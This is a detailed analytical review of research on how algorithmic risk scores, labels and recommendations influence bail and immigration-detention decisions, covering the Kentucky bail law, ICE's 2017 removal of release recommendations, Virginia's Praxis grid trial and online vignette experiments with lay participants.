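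The calculation assumes that judges used labels equally often around both cut-offs, and that they reacted to the labels in much the same way whether they began using them before or after the law. The records can't confirm either assumption.

The estimate of 0.80 for u is also imprecise, because the 2.0-point difference between 7.9 and 9.9 isn't statistically significant. Judges may have been using labels in nearly every case before the law, or in noticeably fewer than 80% of them. Albright's range of 4.6 to 6.2 uses the best estimate of each quantity and ignores the chance error in all of them, so it isn't a margin of error in the usual sense.

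The lowest possible effect of the recommendation is 12.7 − (6.5 ÷ u). That is 3.4 points if u is 0.7, 1.9 points if u is 0.6, and zero if u is about 0.51. For the recommendation to have had no effect, judges would have to have ignored the label in about half of cases before the law, prior felony convictions would have to make no difference to bail, and the label would have to account for the whole 12.7-point gap. This is possible, but very different from what happened at the low/moderate cut-off.

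The extra conditions that judges had to consider for moderate-risk defendants bias the estimate in the opposite direction, because they made the recommendation slightly weaker above the low/moderate cut-off than below it. If this made judges more reluctant to grant lenient bail to people with a score of 6, some of the 9.9-point gap isn't an effect of the label. In that case, judges had been using labels more often than Albright's figure implies, and the recommendation's effect is closer to 6.2.

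The estimates have shrunk as Albright has revised the paper. In March 2024, Albright put the gap between 13 and 14 at 6.1 points before the law and 13.7 after it, a difference of 7.6, and the headline estimate was a 50% increase. McKay's January 2025 summary for the Minneapolis Fed repeated the 50% figure, although Albright had already lowered it to 40% in a November 2024 version. Albright lowered it again to 30–40% in April 2025 and kept that range in a reworded abstract on the bank's website. In a December 2025 CV, Albright (2025) lists the paper as under revision for the *American Economic Journal: Economic Policy*. Where the 50% figure appears elsewhere, it may describe borderline defendants, for whom Albright has replaced it, or the average for all low- and moderate-risk defendants, for whom it still stands as the uncorrected estimate.

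### Defendants with no points at all

Albright's second check uses the roughly 7% of cases that involved a misdemeanour charge and a score of zero. These defendants had a settled address, a means of support, and no convictions, missed court dates or pending cases. A judge could tell within seconds that such a person was low risk, so hearing the word "low" added almost nothing. It therefore shouldn't matter whether the judge had been using labels before the law took effect.

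Lenient bail for this group started at 66% and rose by 14.6 to 15.5 percentage points, depending on the controls, a relative increase of about 22%.

This result is the hardest for the information account to explain. Even if judges learn from a recommendation how risky "moderate" really is, that does little to explain their decisions about a person with no record whom police arrested for something minor, because they already expected that person to come back to court, or at least had good reason to.

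Before the law, a third of these defendants got money bail despite having no risk factors on the checklist. Some judges may have been reacting to the police account of the incident, and others may have set a small sum as a matter of routine. Many of those decisions were evidently open to change, even though the defendants' forecast was already about as favorable as possible. The recommendation's influence extended well beyond people near the cut-off.

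The check still uses high-risk defendants as the comparison group, which is a weakness because they differ from first-time misdemeanour defendants in almost every respect. Something else that happened in the summer of 2011 could have affected one group and not the other, but it would have to have done so suddenly in June, and by about 15 points.

### Is the recommendation stronger than the label?

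Albright's estimates also help test the common claim that a recommendation influences judges more than a score does, though this comparison isn't central to her paper. Kentucky judges didn't hear the score itself, so the recommendation has to be compared with the label.

| What differs | Which defendants | Effect on lenient bail (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| "Low" instead of "moderate", after the law | Scores near 5 and 6 | 9.9 |
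| "Moderate" instead of "high" | Scores near 13 and 14 | 0 to 8.1 |
| Recommendation of lenient bail, corrected for new use of labels | Scores near 13 and 14 | 4.6 to 6.2 |
| Recommendation of lenient bail, uncorrected | All low- and moderate-risk defendants | About 15 |
| Recommendation of lenient bail | Misdemeanours with a score of 0 | 14.6 to 15.5 |

The label affected judges' decisions. At the cut-off between low and moderate risk, the change of label changed the chance of lenient bail by almost 10 percentage points, even though the basic recommendation was the same on both sides. Albright notes that earlier research by Bo Cowgill also found that crossing from one risk label to another changes what happens in criminal proceedings.

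At the moderate/high cut-off, the recommendation accounts for less than half of the 12.7-point gap under any of Albright's assumptions. The rest comes from some mix of the label and prior felony convictions, and how it is divided between them determines whether the label has a larger effect than the recommendation. If felony convictions made no difference, the label's effect is 8.1 points and the recommendation's is 4.6. If they explain the entire gap from before the law, the label had no effect and the recommendation's effect is 6.2 points. The label and the recommendation have equal effects, about 5.2 points each, if felony convictions account for about 2.4 points.

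The share of defendants with a felony conviction rises by about 20 percentage points at the cut-off. To produce the 2.4-point gap at the tie point, a conviction would have to lower a person's chance of lenient bail by about 12 points, which seems possible. For the label to have had no effect at all, a conviction would have to lower that chance by more than 32 points, which is hard to believe in a group where judges grant lenient bail to about one person in six. So the label probably had some effect here as well, though these figures don't show whether it was larger than the recommendation's.

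Knowing what officers told judges on the phone would help settle this. Albright's list of what she heard on eight recorded calls doesn't mention past convictions separately. If judges often didn't learn about an old felony, it can't have affected their decisions much, and the label's effect would be near the top of its range. But the calls are only weak evidence, because they date from 2019, when Kentucky was using a different tool.

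The 9.9-point effect of the "low" label and the 4.6 to 6.2-point effect of the recommendation don't show that the label had more influence, because the estimates cover different defendants. The label's effect was measured around scores of 5 and 6, where the difference-in-differences estimate of the law's effect is 10 points or more. Some of that may come from judges who had just started using labels, but the recommendation could easily have been as strong as the label for those defendants, or stronger.

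The two effects also measure different things. The label effect compares one label with another, while the recommendation effect compares having a recommendation with having none. The label effect therefore can't show what happens when a judge who had no label starts to receive one, and Albright says the Kentucky data can't be used to estimate that. A fair comparison of the two effects would need some judges with no tool, some with a label alone and some with both.

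The results also don't show what judges would have done with the number. Rates of lenient bail fell steadily as scores rose from 0 to 5 but were roughly flat from 6 to 13, even though the checklist rated people at 13 as much riskier than people at 6. Albright's explanation is that judges can easily tell when someone has little or no record, but defendants with several risk factors sound much alike over the phone. A judge who heard "13 out of 24" might have been harsher with Ray than one who heard "moderate", in which case the label was hiding information that would have affected the decision.

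The recommendation could have changed many more decisions in total than the labels did, even if its effect on any one borderline person was smaller. The labels led judges to treat people on either side of a cut-off differently, but the recommendation made lenient bail more common among nine-tenths of all defendants. A legislature that cares about how many people face money bail would reasonably pay most attention to that total.

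The Kentucky evidence supports the claim that judges respond to a recommendation even when they already have the label, but it does not show that they respond to the recommendation more than to the label or a score.

### Twelve weeks, one state and a telephone

Albright's analysis includes only twelve weeks from before the law, which gives just a few monthly figures to check whether trends for low- and moderate-risk defendants were parallel to those for high-risk defendants. They were in those months, but twelve weeks is too short to show a seasonal pattern, and going further back would bring in cases that officers had scored differently.

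Judges had also started receiving the revised labels only in March, three months before the recommendation was added in June. Someone labelled "moderate" in April might have been labelled "high" in February with the same record. If judges needed time to learn what the revised labels meant, their decisions would have changed somewhat even without the recommendation. This is probably not the main explanation, because learning is usually gradual and the rate of lenient bail jumped when the law took effect. It is still a reason for caution about the exact size of the gaps before the law, which every step of the correction depends on.

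Kentucky's bail process is unusual. When judges set bail by phone, they had little to consider besides the officer's summary. A recommendation might count for less in a courtroom where lawyers argue about the particular person. Kentucky also bans commercial bail bonds, as only four states did in 2022. Elsewhere, a defendant who can't afford the full sum can often pay a bond agent a fee to get out. Without that option, money bail in Kentucky is more likely to mean jail. A judge who dislikes jailing people for being poor may have been especially ready to accept a reason not to set money bail.

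The recommendation was unusually forceful because it came in a statute, which carries more authority than a suggestion from a county's pretrial staff. Albright's estimate is best read as the effect of this legally backed recommendation on judges who could still refuse it. The estimate is an average over two years and many judges, so it does not show that the effect later declined or that Black and white defendants benefited to different degrees.

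Albright thinks judges changed their decisions because the recommendation made a bad outcome less damaging to them. As she told McKay, "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature". Lenient bail rose only for the defendants the recommendation covered, which fits her explanation. But court records don't include judges' reasons, and lenient bail would have risen for the same defendants if judges with a queue of calls had chosen the option that didn't require an explanation.

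## Recommendations removed or added elsewhere: immigration detention and Virginia's pretrial agencies

If recommendations affect decisions in Kentucky, they should also affect decisions elsewhere when officials start getting different advice about similar people. In 2017, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that detains and deports immigrants, stopped its risk tool from recommending release. Virginia ran a trial in 2013–14 in which some pretrial agencies received a grid for turning a risk score into a recommendation. Like Kentucky's, both results suggest that recommendations affect decisions, but in both places other things changed along with the recommendation.

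### How ICE decides whom to detain

ICE can hold people while an immigration court decides whether to deport them. The law requires detention for some, such as those with certain convictions. ICE can keep the rest in custody, release them on a bond of at least $1,500, or release them without bond.

*Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump* (Koulish and Evans, 2020) describes how ICE decides whether to detain someone. ICE staff enter the person's interview answers and database records into a tool called the Risk Classification Assessment. The tool rates danger to the public and flight risk as low, medium or high, and a rule converts the two ratings into a recommendation. An ICE officer agrees with the recommendation or gives reasons for disagreeing. A supervisor then reads the recommendation and the officer's comments and makes the final decision. The detained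 person can ask an immigration judge to review that decision, but this can take weeks or months.

When the tool launched nationally in January 2013, it could recommend release, detention without bond, or detention with a suggested bond, or leave the case to the supervisor. The Obama administration wanted it to steer officers away from detaining low-risk people. Koulish and Calvo (2019), in *The Human Factor*, trace this to the idea of a "nudge", a way of presenting a choice that gently encourages one option but lets people refuse it.

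ICE removed the bond recommendation from its risk assessment tool in February 2015. Among people in the New York area whom the law allowed ICE to release, Koulish and Evans count 559 bonds in 3,920 cases in 2014, 45 in 1,926 cases in 2015, and 1 in 1,525 cases in 2016. A court declaration published by the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU, 2020) gives about the same date for the change. An ICE spokesperson quoted in Vice's *ICE Modified Its Risk Assessment Software So It Automatically Recommends Detention* said the tool could still make recommendations on bond, which is hard to reconcile with those figures.

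The near-disappearance of bond is weaker evidence than it looks that staff do what the tool recommends. ICE also rewrote the scoring that month, so that anyone who had arrived recently counted as a flight risk. And New York staff became harsher even where the recommendation stayed the same. The share of people with two "low" labels whom ICE released fell from 50–70% to 30–40%, although the tool still recommended releasing them. The new scoring changed who got two "low" labels, which may explain part of that fall.

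### The end of release recommendations

On 5 June 2017 ICE removed the release recommendation as well. Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, compares decisions made shortly before and after that date. This is a regression discontinuity that uses the date instead of the risk score. People who came into custody in late May probably resembled those who came in mid-June, so a sudden drop in releases should come from something that changed between those times.

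Releases, with or without bond, fell from around 10% of decisions to around 5%. After the change, the tool recommended detention in more than 90% of cases, and officers followed those recommendations at only a slightly lower rate than before. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who ordered a release against the tool's recommendation.

Removing the release recommendation may not have caused most of the fall, because ICE also cut referrals to supervisors by two-thirds. The tool makes no recommendation in a referred case. Referrals made up less than a tenth of cases after the change, so they could have made up as many as three in ten before it. The tool now recommended detention for many people it would previously have referred. The invented figures below, for 100 people before the change and 100 after, show how much this could matter.

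| Tool's output | People before | Released before | People after | Released after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Refer to supervisor | 27 | 6 | 9 | 2 |
| Detain | 67 | 2 | 91 | 3 |
| **Total** | **100** | **10** | **100** | **5** |

In this example, supervisors release two in nine referred cases both before and after the change, and staff release about 3% of people against the tool's advice. Releases still halve. Only two of the original ten followed a release recommendation, so most of the drop comes from the cut in referrals.

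The abstract of Hausman's article attributes the fall to the removal of the release recommendation, but the design can't support a claim that specific. The cut in referrals is a smaller problem for the broader claim that advice matters, because replacing no recommendation with "detain" also changes the advice. A bigger problem is that ICE changed the flight-risk scores too. Hausman can't separate the effect of the new scores from the effect of the new recommendations, so some of the fall may come from staff reacting to a different score.

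### Officers who already disagreed

ICE staff were rejecting the tool's advice well before June 2017. Koulish and Calvo examined 1.4 million cases from 2012 to 2016, during which ICE used 19 versions of the algorithm. Staff disagreed with the tool more often when it rated someone low risk than high risk. As the 2016 election approached, the disagreement rate among officers rose from about 4% to almost 14%, with no change to the algorithm that would explain it. Koulish and Calvo argue that ICE kept editing the tool to reduce disagreement.

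The same thing seems to have happened in 2017. In February the new administration told officers to treat all immigration violations alike. Koulish and Evans report that in New York, disagreement in cases with a low public-safety risk rose from about 15% that month to almost 40% in May. It fell quickly in June, when the tool stopped recommending release. They interpret this as staff influencing the recommendations at least as much as the reverse.

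This disagreement can't by itself explain Hausman's result, because it built up over several months and the drop in early June was sudden. But it affects what the result means. By Hausman's count, officers had been overriding release recommendations well over half the time, so ICE was removing advice that its staff mostly ignored. If ICE had done so in 2013, when staff may have been more willing to release people, the effect could have been quite different.

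Officers almost never overrode a recommendation to detain. The Intercept (2020) reports that the New York office had departed from the tool less than 1% of the time since 2017, though for most of that period the tool recommended what many of the staff already wanted to do.

Fear of blame would produce this lopsided pattern, but so would a preference for detention. ICE officers also answer to supervisors. When management deletes "release" from the software, an officer can reasonably take that as an instruction, and a supervisor can reverse the decision of an officer who chooses release anyway. Hausman suspects that this lack of independence explains why officers so rarely overrode recommendations to detain. Judges who ignore a recommendation have much less to fear from superiors, so the ICE result may overstate the effect of the same change in a criminal court.

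### Virginia's grid

Virginia's experiment tested how recommendations affect judges. Pretrial officers there already gave each defendant a score from 0 to 9 based on eight risk factors, sorted the scores into five labels, and advised the court for or against release. They had no rule for turning a label into advice, so each officer used their own judgment.

The grid, called the Praxis, crosses the five risk levels with eight categories of charge, and each of the 40 boxes contains a recommendation for or against lenient bail. Thirty are in favor, including all eight at each of the two lowest risk levels but only three of the eight at the highest.

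Danner, VanNostrand and Spruance (2015), in *Risk-Based Pretrial Release Recommendation and Supervision Guidelines*, randomly assigned Virginia's 29 pretrial agencies to four groups. Two groups got the grid, along with training for their staff and others in the local justice system. One group with the grid and one without it also got training in supervising defendants after release. The trial ran for a year from July 2013.

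| Outcome | Without the grid | With the grid | Difference (percentage points) | Adjusted odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer recommends lenient bail | 23.9% | 37.6% | 13.7 | 2.28 |
| Judge grants lenient bail | 8.9% | 14.5% | 5.6 | 1.89 |

Danner and colleagues report that, with the grid, officers were "2.3 times more likely" to recommend release and judges released defendants 1.9 times more often. The state's own slides (Rose 2018, *Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument (VPRAI) & Praxis Overview*) repeat both figures. Both are odds ratios, which are easy to misread. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. For officers, the odds of recommending lenient bail were 0.60 with the grid (37.6 ÷ 62.4) and 0.31 without it (23.9 ÷ 76.1), a ratio of 1.9. Adjusting for risk label, charge, age, sex and race raises the ratio to 2.3. In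 terms of probability, the grid made officers about 1.6 times as likely to recommend lenient bail and judges about 1.6 times as likely to grant it.

The effect on judges is still large relative to where they started, but they did not follow most recommendations for lenient bail. Across the whole trial, judges granted it to about 29% of the people for whom officers recommended it and to about 4% of everyone else.

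Danner and colleagues take the gap between those two groups as evidence that officers' advice strongly influences judges. Some of the gap surely exists because officers recommend lenient bail for people to whom judges would have granted it anyway. If the advice caused the whole gap, each extra recommendation would raise a defendant's chance of lenient bail by about 26 percentage points, and 13.7 extra recommendations per 100 defendants would produce about 3.5 extra grants. The actual difference was 5.6, so even on this generous assumption, about two points came from something other than officers changing their advice. The training could have made judges more receptive, or the judges in those places could have been more lenient to begin with. The trial report's regressions also show a difference among defendants with the same recommendation from the officer, whose odds of lenient bail were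 about 1.4 times as high where agencies used the grid.

The extra leniency doesn't seem to have led to more missed court dates. Among defendants under pretrial supervision, the odds of missing court were about a fifth lower in the groups with the grid. But the grid also changed which defendants officers supervised, so this comparison is less reliable than the one for bail decisions.

### Criticisms of the trial

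Megan Stevenson, whose work on Kentucky supports the sceptical view of risk tools, has criticised the Virginia trial for its small number of units, its incomplete reporting and its authors' ties to the tool.

The trial covered 32,760 defendants, but the researchers randomised agencies rather than individual defendants, and 29 agencies split four ways leaves about seven in each group. If one agency happens to work with an unusually lenient judge, hundreds of that judge's decisions fall in the same group. The trial's regressions treat every defendant as a separate observation, so they overstate the certainty of the results.

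Officers followed the grid in 85% of cases in one of the two groups that had it and 76% in the other. The only planned difference between these groups was the training in supervising people after release, which had no obvious bearing on bail advice. Since two groups with the same grid differed by nine points, chance differences between agencies could account for much of the 5.6-point gap between judges with and without it.

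The trial's results tables don't include rates of lenient bail from before the trial, which would show whether the groups started out alike. The tables for judges also leave out about a quarter of the cases from agencies without the grid, but only 9% of the cases from agencies with it. These missing cases probably don't account for the whole result. If the missing cases from agencies with the grid resembled the recorded ones, judges would have had to grant lenient bail in about 31% of the missing cases from agencies without the grid to close the gap. That is more than three times the rate in those agencies' recorded cases.

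VanNostrand, one of the trial's authors, wrote the 2003 report that introduced Virginia's risk score and was the lead author of the 2011 report that introduced the grid. Her firm, Luminosity, worked with the state to design the grid and later published the trial. These ties make the missing information more of a problem, since outsiders have less to check the authors' choices against, but they don't make the numbers wrong.

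### How the three changes compare

| | Kentucky, 2011 | ICE, 2017 | Virginia, 2013–14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Judges | Officers, then supervisors | Judges |
| Advice before | Risk label, no recommendation | Labels and a recommendation or referral | Risk score and the officer's own recommendation |
| Advice after | Same label, plus a recommendation of lenient bail for most defendants | A recommendation to detain in over nine-tenths of cases | Same score, with the officer's recommendation guided by a grid |
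| What else changed | Judges had to consider the label | Flight-risk scores | Training for staff and others in the justice system |
| Effect on release | Lenient bail up about 15 points | Releases down about 5 points | Lenient bail up 5.6 points |

Kentucky is still the best test of how adding a recommendation affects the decisions of judges who already have a risk label. Virginia's trial also held the scoring system constant, and it was randomised, but every judge in it was already getting recommendations, so it can't show what those judges would have done with a score and no advice. It measures the effect of recommending lenient bail for more people, with a written rule and a training programme behind the advice, which is useful to a court that already has pretrial officers.

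The ICE study is the weakest at isolating the effect of recommendations, because the scores changed along with them. But it includes recommendations that became harsher, which Kentucky can't test because its law never recommended jail. ICE's decisions became harsher too, so recommendations don't seem to have to be lenient to influence decisions. It is much less clear whether judges would follow advice to detain as closely. Hausman cites earlier research in which criminal-court judges overrode more than half of such recommendations.

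## Online experiments with lay participants

In Kentucky, in Virginia and at ICE, something else always changed along with the advice. Researchers can avoid this problem online because they can change one line on the screen and keep everything else the same. For instance, they could show a thousand people Ray's record and risk score, and show a random half of them a recommendation to release him too.

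Several teams ran online experiments on bail between 2019 and 2021. They gave people a score or a prediction, and compared its effect with that of no advice or of the same advice presented differently. The results provide a fair amount of evidence about how people react to algorithms, but none of the experiments compared a score with an explicit recommendation, so they can't show whether a recommendation has more influence.

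### What a vignette can isolate

These experiments use vignettes, short written cases taken from real court records, so the researchers know which defendants later got into trouble. Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019) explain in *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance* why they preferred vignettes to comparing real courts. Courts with and without a risk tool also differ in their laws, judges and defendants, and a court that already cared about accuracy may have been more likely to buy the tool. With vignettes, researchers can show the same defendant with and without the tool's advice.

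A vignette leaves out most of what makes the decision hard for a judge. Participants' answers don't send anyone to jail, and newspapers don't find out who gave them. Judges may worry about promotion, re-election or being reversed by a higher court. They decide cases for years alongside colleagues with settled habits, while an online participant works through 30 to 50 cases in one sitting. Participants have no legal training and may not know that the law requires judges to set the lowest bail that will serve its purpose.

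Lay participants in online experiments aren't blamed for their decisions. This is sometimes an advantage, because if a recommendation changes their decisions, reputational cover can't be the reason. But a recommendation that had no effect online might still influence judges, who can use it to protect themselves from blame.

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues also justify testing lay people on the grounds that judges differ in their experience and local attitudes. This seems a weak reason, because random assignment would spread those differences evenly across groups of judges, as it does for other participants. The practical obstacle to testing judges is finding enough of them.

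### When the answer is already filled in

Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, came closest to testing a default. In March 2019 they recruited 1,156 people for a bail task on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Each person read profiles of 40 defendants and estimated, in steps of 10%, the chance that each defendant would miss court or be rearrested.

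Green and Chen randomly assigned participants to six versions of the task. Participants earned more for more accurate estimates of the probability of pretrial misconduct. Each estimate scored 1 − (estimate − outcome)², where the outcome was 1 if the defendant committed misconduct and 0 otherwise. An estimate of 40% therefore scored 0.64 if the defendant committed misconduct and 0.84 otherwise.

| What participants saw | People | Average accuracy score |
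|---|---|---|
| Profile only | 191 | 0.750 |
| Profile and risk score | 200 | 0.774 |
| The same, with the risk score already filled in as the answer | 195 | Not significantly different from 0.774 |
| Profile first, then the risk score and a chance to revise | 186 | 0.782 |
| Risk score with the main reasons for it | 174 | Not significantly different from 0.774 |
| Risk score, then the real outcome after each answer | 210 | 0.751 |

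The algorithm alone scored 0.803, so people did worse with its help than they would have by copying it.

Pre-filling the answer made no detectable difference to accuracy in this task or in a parallel loan task with 732 people. Any effect was probably small, because with groups of about the same size Green and Chen detected the 0.008 gain from letting people answer first and then revise.

Defaults may still matter in court. The form in the experiment was pre-filled with an estimate, such as 40%, and didn't recommend release or detention. Participants could change the estimate with one click, whereas a Kentucky judge had to give a reason for departing from the default. Accuracy is also an indirect measure of influence, since two groups can be equally accurate while following the algorithm to different degrees. However, Green and Chen found that groups who matched the algorithm more often were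 more accurate, which makes it less likely that similar accuracy hides a large difference in influence.

People who gave a first answer before seeing each defendant's score did best. Those first answers already averaged 0.772, compared with 0.750 for people who never saw a score, a difference that makes up about two-thirds of their total gain. They seem to have learned from the scores on earlier cases, since their first answers improved over the course of the task. If judges learn in the same way, a trial that shows the same judge the tool in only some cases will understate its effect.

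Telling participants the real outcome after each case reduced the share of answers that matched the algorithm, from 43% on the first case to an average of 26% afterwards. An outcome is always yes or no, and participants began answering 0% or 100% far more often.

Courts could also vary when they show advice. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, designed a system that offers advice only when it is likely to help the decision maker.

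### A bare score changes more than beliefs

*Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2021) tested whether risk scores change how much weight people give to risk in bail decisions, as well as how they estimate it. The bail half of the experiment had 1,040 participants. Three-quarters of them decided whether to release or detain 30 defendants, and the rest estimated the risk for 40. Half of each group saw a risk score, shown as a percentage without a recommended action.

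Seeing the score lowered the average detention rate from 44.5% to 42.1% and the average estimate of risk from 40.6% to 38.9%. On these averages alone, participants appear to have detained slightly fewer defendants because they judged them slightly less risky.

Green and Chen found that seeing a risk score affected decisions to detain even among people who perceived the same level of risk, so the score did more than inform their estimates. At a perceived risk of 30%, seeing the score reduced the chance of detention by 6.3 percentage points. At 60%, it increased the chance by 8.7 points. In their fitted model, the effect changes direction at a perceived risk of about 42%. The average change is small because these opposite effects partly cancel out.

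Participants who had seen the score didn't seem to notice that risk counted for more in their decisions. Afterwards, they expressed less support for basing decisions on risk than those who hadn't seen it. This is a reason to be careful with interviews and surveys in which judges describe what influences them.

The result complicates the usual distinction between scores and recommendations. Albright argues that a recommendation can affect decisions through people's preferences as well as their predictions, and here a score without a recommendation seems to do the same.

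The bail result may have another explanation. Green and Chen didn't ask the people who made decisions to estimate risk, because asking would have made them think about it. They used the other group's average estimate instead. Without a score, people probably disagree a lot about a defendant's risk, so their decisions will follow that average only loosely. Seeing the same score should bring their private estimates closer together, and their decisions would then follow the average more closely even if nobody had changed how much risk they were willing to accept.

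That explanation doesn't work for the loans half of the experiment. Seeing the score lowered participants' average estimate of default risk from 38.5% to 24.3%, yet they rejected about the same share of applicants, 22.1% without the score and 23.1% with it. Green and Chen's simulations suggest that participants would have rejected only 14.9% if they had believed the new estimates and kept their old standard for rejection.

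The stated percentages may never have meant very much. In *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (2021), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues ask whether a researcher can infer someone's yes-or-no prediction from the probability they state. If someone says "38%" mainly to mean "not that likely", a tool could correct the number without changing their judgment, and the loan decision would then stay the same.

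### Anchors that look like information

Michelle Vaccaro and Jim Waldo tested how much a false risk score could change people's own ratings. They used scores from COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, for 40 real defendants from Broward County, Florida. One group saw each score lowered by 3 points and the other saw it raised by 3, within the limits of a ten-point scale. Participants then gave each defendant a risk score of their own. These averaged 3.88 in the group shown lowered scores and 5.96 in the group shown raised ones. The gap between the two groups' ratings was, on average, a little over half the gap between the false scores they saw.

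Vaccaro and Waldo call this anchoring. But the participants had no reason to think the scores were false, and someone who trusts a tool should give a higher answer when the tool gives a higher score. To distinguish anchoring from a reasonable use of information, researchers need a number that participants know is irrelevant. Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack had legal professionals roll rigged dice before sentencing a hypothetical shoplifter. Those who rolled low chose five months on average, and those who rolled high chose eight.

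Participants in the COMPAS experiment could also copy the score easily, because they answered on the same scale. A judge has to convert the score into a different kind of decision, such as a bail amount, which may weaken the score's influence.

In an earlier experiment with 225 people, Vaccaro and Waldo found that genuine COMPAS scores made no significant difference to accuracy. People were right 54.2% of the time without the score and 51.0% with it, although COMPAS itself was right 65% of the time. The score may still have influenced people's answers, since changes for the better and for the worse could have roughly cancelled out.

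### "Will" and "will not"

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues showed participants a yes-or-no prediction instead of a risk score. They asked 103 Americans, most of whom had served on a jury, whether each of 50 defendants would commit a crime within two years. After each answer, participants learned that a computer program predicted the defendant "will" or "will not" do so, and that the program was right 68% of the time. They could then change their answer.

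Participants changed 390 of 5,150 answers, or 7.6%. This figure understates the program's influence, because participants had already agreed with it 72% of the time. In the 1,458 cases where they disagreed, they switched to its answer 340 times, or 23%. The other 50 changes went against the program. Having to commit to an answer first probably also reduced the effect, since some people don't like to contradict themselves.

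According to Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, predictions of good behaviour had the stronger effect. Participants changed 8.45% of their answers after reading "will not" and 5.7% after reading "will". But they began much more pessimistic than the program, so "will not" contradicted them more often and had more chances to change their answers. It conflicted with 1,149 first answers and 939 final ones, a fall of 18%. "Will" conflicted with 309 first answers and 229 final ones, a fall of 26%. So when the program disagreed with participants, its harsher prediction was, if anything, more persuasive. The comparison is rough because the two predictions concerned different defendants, but it suggests that an algorithm can push people towards harshness as well as leniency when they have no scandal to fear.

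The team then used money to imitate the pressures on a judge, with 20 new participants for each payment scheme. Paying for correct answers didn't make people more responsive to the program. Making one kind of mistake more expensive changed their first answers, as expected, but not how they then reacted to the advice.

Paying people to follow the program did work. In both versions of this scheme, a participant earned 10 pence for agreeing with the program, even when it was wrong. The versions differed in what happened to people who disagreed:

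- In the mild version, they gained 50 pence if they were right and lost 20 pence if they were wrong.
- In the strict version, they gained 20 pence if they were right and lost 50 pence if they were wrong.

The share of answers that people changed after seeing the prediction rose by 6.2 percentage points in the mild version and 7.9 in the strict one, roughly doubling in both. The difference between the two versions was not significant.

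This is odd, because the incentives were very different. Let p be a participant's chance of being right when they disagree. In the mild version, disagreeing pays better if 50p − 20(1 − p) is more than 10, so p must be above 43%. In the strict version, p must be above 86%. Anyone who thinks their own answer is more likely right than wrong should therefore stick to it in the mild version, but people still changed their answers more often. They may have liked the certain 10 pence or taken the payment as a hint about what the researchers wanted.

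This is the most relevant lay result for the theory that judges want cover. The scheme guaranteed that participants would not suffer for following bad advice, much as a statute might protect a judge, and they became more willing to change their answers. But the researchers supplied that protection, so the experiment can't show that a recommendation provides any in real life. The groups were also small, with 20 people in each.

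### Warnings

Courts can add a warning to a score as well as a recommendation. *State v. Loomis*, a 2017 *Harvard Law Review* comment, discusses a Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling that required warnings before judges use algorithmic risk assessments in sentencing.

*Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations* (Engel and Grgić-Hlača, 2021) tested whether warnings about the limits of machine advice affect bail decisions, using 50 past cases and 878 lay people with jury experience. According to a summary from Max Planck Law, the warnings changed participants' risk estimates and confidence, but not their bail decisions. Putting the warnings in plainer language didn't help, and neither did telling participants how inaccurate such predictions are.

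When the researchers used stronger measures, combining striking graphical warnings with feedback and payment for accuracy, people followed the advice less often, but they did so in the cases where the advice was closer to the truth.

In this experiment, participants' beliefs changed but their decisions did not. In Green and Chen's bail experiment, decisions changed in ways that beliefs couldn't explain. An experiment that measures only risk estimates, like the one with the pre-filled answers, may therefore predict people's decisions poorly.

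### The missing comparison

None of these experiments compares a recommendation with a score. Green and Chen's test of a pre-filled answer compares two ways of showing a score. Their 2021 experiment compares showing a score with showing none, as does Vaccaro and Waldo's test of accuracy. In the anchoring test, everyone saw a score and only its size differed. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues compare people's answers before and after they see a prediction, and the experiment on warnings keeps the prediction the same and changes the text around it.

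The unqualified "will not" comes closest to a recommendation, because a reader could easily take it as a suggestion to release. Like Kentucky's labels, it also depends on a cut-off that readers don't see, so a 5% risk and a 45% risk may produce the same message. But participants never saw the number on its own, so the experiment can't show whether replacing it with a yes-or-no prediction was more persuasive.

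Experiments with more expert participants also don't compare risk scores with explicit recommendations. Green and Chen describe a small experiment in which 83 law students gave a high-risk defendant a longer sentence and a low-risk defendant a shorter one when they saw a risk assessment. Both this experiment and the vignette study of 340 judges by Skeem and colleagues compared having an assessment with having none.

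*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) analyses a randomised trial in a court in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge received the Public Safety Assessment in a random selection of first hearings. The package included the risk scores and a recommendation for either cash bail or release on a signature. In the remaining hearings the judge got neither, so the trial measures their combined effect and cannot separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the scores.

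A direct test wouldn't be hard to design. All participants would see the score and learn in advance the rule that turns scores into recommendations. Some would also see the recommendation, which would add no information because they already knew the rule. The researchers would collect both decisions and risk estimates. They could also vary the stated source of the recommendation, since "the legislature recommends release" may carry more weight than "the computer recommends release".

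People who claim that recommendations beat scores need evidence from a test like this, and these lay experiments don't supply it.

### Would judges react the same way?

Green and Chen give two reasons to think that results from lay participants apply to judges. First, other research has found that judges are prone to many of the same biases as everyone else, and that finance professionals are sometimes more prone to them. Second, they argue that participants in their earlier experiments behaved much like judges who use risk tools in practice, including in the racial differences reported in *Disparate Interactions* (2019).

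Results from lay participants may not apply to judges because professional knowledge and identity affect how people respond to a tool, as Green and Chen accept. They cite research in which experts made worse use of algorithmic forecasts than lay people did, and other research in which experts managed to override some of a tool's errors.

Child welfare workers are a useful comparison because they make serious decisions about families, and some use risk scores. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied verbatim transcripts of workers' discussions and found that they disregarded mid-range scores but paid attention to extreme ones. Judge Williams described the same habit to Esthappan. If this is common among professionals, an average effect from an online experiment will overstate the effect for defendants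 with mid-range scores, like Ray, and understate it for those with very low or very high scores.

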